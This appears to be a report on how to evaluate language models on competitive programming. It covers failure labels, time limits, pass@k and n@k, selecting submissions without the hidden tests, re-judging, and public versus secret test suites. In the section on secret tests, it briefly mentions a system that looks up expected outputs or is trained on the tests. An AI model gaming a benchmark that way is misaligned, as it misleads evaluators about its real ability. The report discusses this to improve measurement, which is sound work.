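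The report should also explain how it labels a program that fails in more than one way. For example, a solution to the largest-sum problem with both A's wrong starting value and B's slow algorithm gives wrong answers for all-negative lists and runs out of time on full-length ones. *Idea First, Code Later* labels a program by its first failure, so it would record a wrong answer if the all-negative lists came first. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* ranks failures by severity and would record a timeout.

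Time limits mean little unless the evaluator also reports the hardware. Program B needs about five seconds for a full-length list on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. It fails the problem's one-second limit but would pass under the six seconds per test that *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* allows on LiveCodeBench. For a set of short Python tasks, the same paper uses EvalPlus's rule, which adjusts to the machine's speed by allowing four times the reference solution's running time, or one second if that is longer.

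*InteractBench* (2026) is a good model for reporting these details. It names the compiler, version and settings, and it limits processor time so that other work on the machine doesn't count against a program. A separate limit on elapsed time stops programs that hang. Even on an official judge, identical code can get different verdicts on resubmission, as Zhou and colleagues note. Time and memory failures made up 8.2% of the runs in their study.

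Anyone who builds a substitute test suite should measure how well it works as well as describe how it was made. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 53-problem Codeforces benchmark with small tests for correctness, large random tests, and some edge cases found by searching for inputs that separate failed submissions from correct ones. That description is useful, but only a comparison with known verdicts can show how often such tests are wrong. *InteractBench* made a small comparison by submitting five model-written programs per task to the official judge, where the site allowed it, and checking that the verdicts agreed. Five programs are enough to reveal a badly broken suite but too few to measure a low error rate for one problem.

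### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes every test. An estimate of it is noisy if it comes from only *k* programs per problem, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem when they tested Codex on HumanEval.

If a model writes five programs for a problem and two are correct, pass@2 is the share of possible pairs that contain at least one correct program. Five programs make ten pairs. Three of those pairs combine two of the three wrong programs, and the other seven contain at least one correct program, so pass@2 is 70%. In general, pass@k is 1 minus the share of possible sets of *k* programs that contain only wrong ones. The evaluator calculates it for each problem and averages the results.

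Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating 1 − 0.6² = 64% from the 40% success rate is biased. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. If it writes two programs, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

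Neither method can reliably predict the result of many more attempts than the evaluator made. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of its first eight attempts about two times in three, but it will almost certainly solve the problem within 100. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that when *k* is much larger than the number of runs, the results give a useful lower bound on pass@k, but the upper bound is close to 100% if some problems remain unsolved.

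Pass@k also assumes that the model can submit every program it writes. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues used n@k, the share of problems solved when a system writes *k* programs and submits at most *n* of them. Suppose the sample tests reject two of the three wrong programs in the five-program example, leaving two correct programs and one wrong one. Submitting one at random solves the problem 67% of the time, so 1@5 is 67%. Submitting two always solves it, so 2@5 is 100%. The same five programs have a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@5 of 100%.

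The difference can be large. In 2021, Codex solved 4% of introductory APPS problems when it wrote one program per problem. When it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted one that passed the samples, it solved 23%. Chen and colleagues called the second figure "filtered pass@1", but in AlphaCode's notation it is 1@1000, which includes the number of programs generated.

### Choosing without the hidden tests

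Li and colleagues let a system choose its submissions using only information that contestants have, such as the sample tests. If the choice uses the hidden tests, the result is really pass@k, because the system has in effect submitted all its candidate programs.

Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one program each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and submitted the one it had rated most probable, it solved 44.5%. Using the hidden tests to choose among the 100 raised the figure to 77.5%. Someone using a coding assistant doesn't have those tests, so 77.5% measures how often the model can produce a passing program in 100 tries rather than how often the user would receive one.

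Using the hidden tests to search for a passing program can also find wrong programs that the tests miss. If each wrong program has an independent 2% chance of passing a suite, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs will pass.

A system that revises and resubmits its program after getting a verdict is using information from the hidden tests. Its attempts are no longer independent, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply. How much information the system gets depends on whether the judge returns only a rejection, the number of the failed test, the failed input or subtask scores. The evaluator should therefore state what feedback the system received and report its scores after the first and last submissions.

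In *Agents that Matter* (2026), agents may run a LiveCodeBench problem's sample tests while they work, and the hidden tests then grade one final program. This is still a single submission, but the report should mention the tools because they may raise the score. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a Codeforces rating of 2,116 with one attempt and no tools, while OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. With ten attempts but no tools, the rating for o4-mini's medium setting rose from 1,793 to 2,334. The *LiveCodeBench Pro* team suspected that tools explained most of the remaining gap.

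### What three benchmarks publish

Three contest benchmarks from 2025 each cover part of the list.

| Item | ProBench | *LiveCodeBench Pro* | *AetherCode* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | pass@1 | Rating, and pass@1 by difficulty | pass@1 |
| More attempts | pass@2, 4 and 8 | Up to pass@10 for some models | pass@2 and 4 |
| Types of failure | Yes, with timeouts and wrong answers combined | Detailed comparison of 125 rejected o3-mini programs with 125 human ones | None |
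| Uncertainty | None | 95% intervals for some ratings by topic | None |
| Tests | Original judges | Official tests | Mostly its own, with TPR and TNR |

*LiveCodeBench Pro* also reports the average cost and length of each model's answers, which helps readers compare attempt budgets. The UK government's evaluation library has a version of the benchmark that judges C++ programs in its own software. Evaluators should therefore state which version produced a score, because the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the judge.

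*AetherCode* (2025) publishes the most about its tests, but its results would be easier to interpret with intervals and counts. On its 456 problems, o4-mini-high scored 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32.7%. A single-run score at that level has a margin of error of about four points either way as an estimate of performance on new problems, and averaging four runs narrows it slightly. On the 20 hardest problems, the two models scored 3.8% and 2.5%, which is three and two successes in 80 attempts, at four attempts per problem.

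### When the tests change

Setters and researchers keep finding faults in test suites, including the official ones, as Xie and colleagues did at AtCoder. Correcting a suite makes new scores more accurate but no longer comparable with old ones. If three of the 52 accepted programs fail the new tests, the model's score falls to 49%, and it may appear to rank below another model that scored 51% on the old tests.

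An evaluator can avoid this by numbering each version of the test suite, keeping every program, and running the old programs on the new tests. Zhou and colleagues published the result of every run but not the code, in keeping with the limits on using LeetCode's judge, so nobody else can re-judge their models' programs.

Re-judging programs on a different system can also change some verdicts. When *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) re-graded published programs by DeepSeek-V3 on a local system, 98.3% of the verdicts matched the originals. An evaluator should therefore rerun the old tests on the new system before running the new ones. If the score falls from 52% to 51% on the old tests and then to 49% on the new ones, the new tests account for two of the three percentage points lost.

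A system that received feedback from the old tests can't get a fair new score this way. It stopped working on a problem once those tests accepted its program, and might have fixed the fault if they had rejected it. The evaluator has to either run the whole system again or label the new score as a re-judging of old output.

### Public or secret tests?

Publishing the tests lets other people find mistakes in them. Gao and colleagues found the causes of LiveCodeBench's false rejections because they could examine how it graded the programs. *AetherCode* also argues for an open benchmark with its own tests, since it lets researchers experiment freely without depending on a website.

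But published tests can end up in a model's training data. NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the aim is to prevent models from seeing the data in advance. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text, so it doesn't yet offer a secret test of contest programming.

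Secret tests only partly protect a contest benchmark. The problems and many accepted solutions usually become public after the contest, and a model that has learned a solution can pass the tests without having seen them. New problems protect better against this. Secrecy is more useful against a developer who trains a model on the tests, or a system that looks up the expected outputs.

A reasonable compromise, though this is an inference, is to keep the current suite private and publish it when a new version replaces it. Until then, the evaluator can publish the suite's error rates and let outside experts inspect it in confidence. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the test files. After the release, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the files are the ones originally used.
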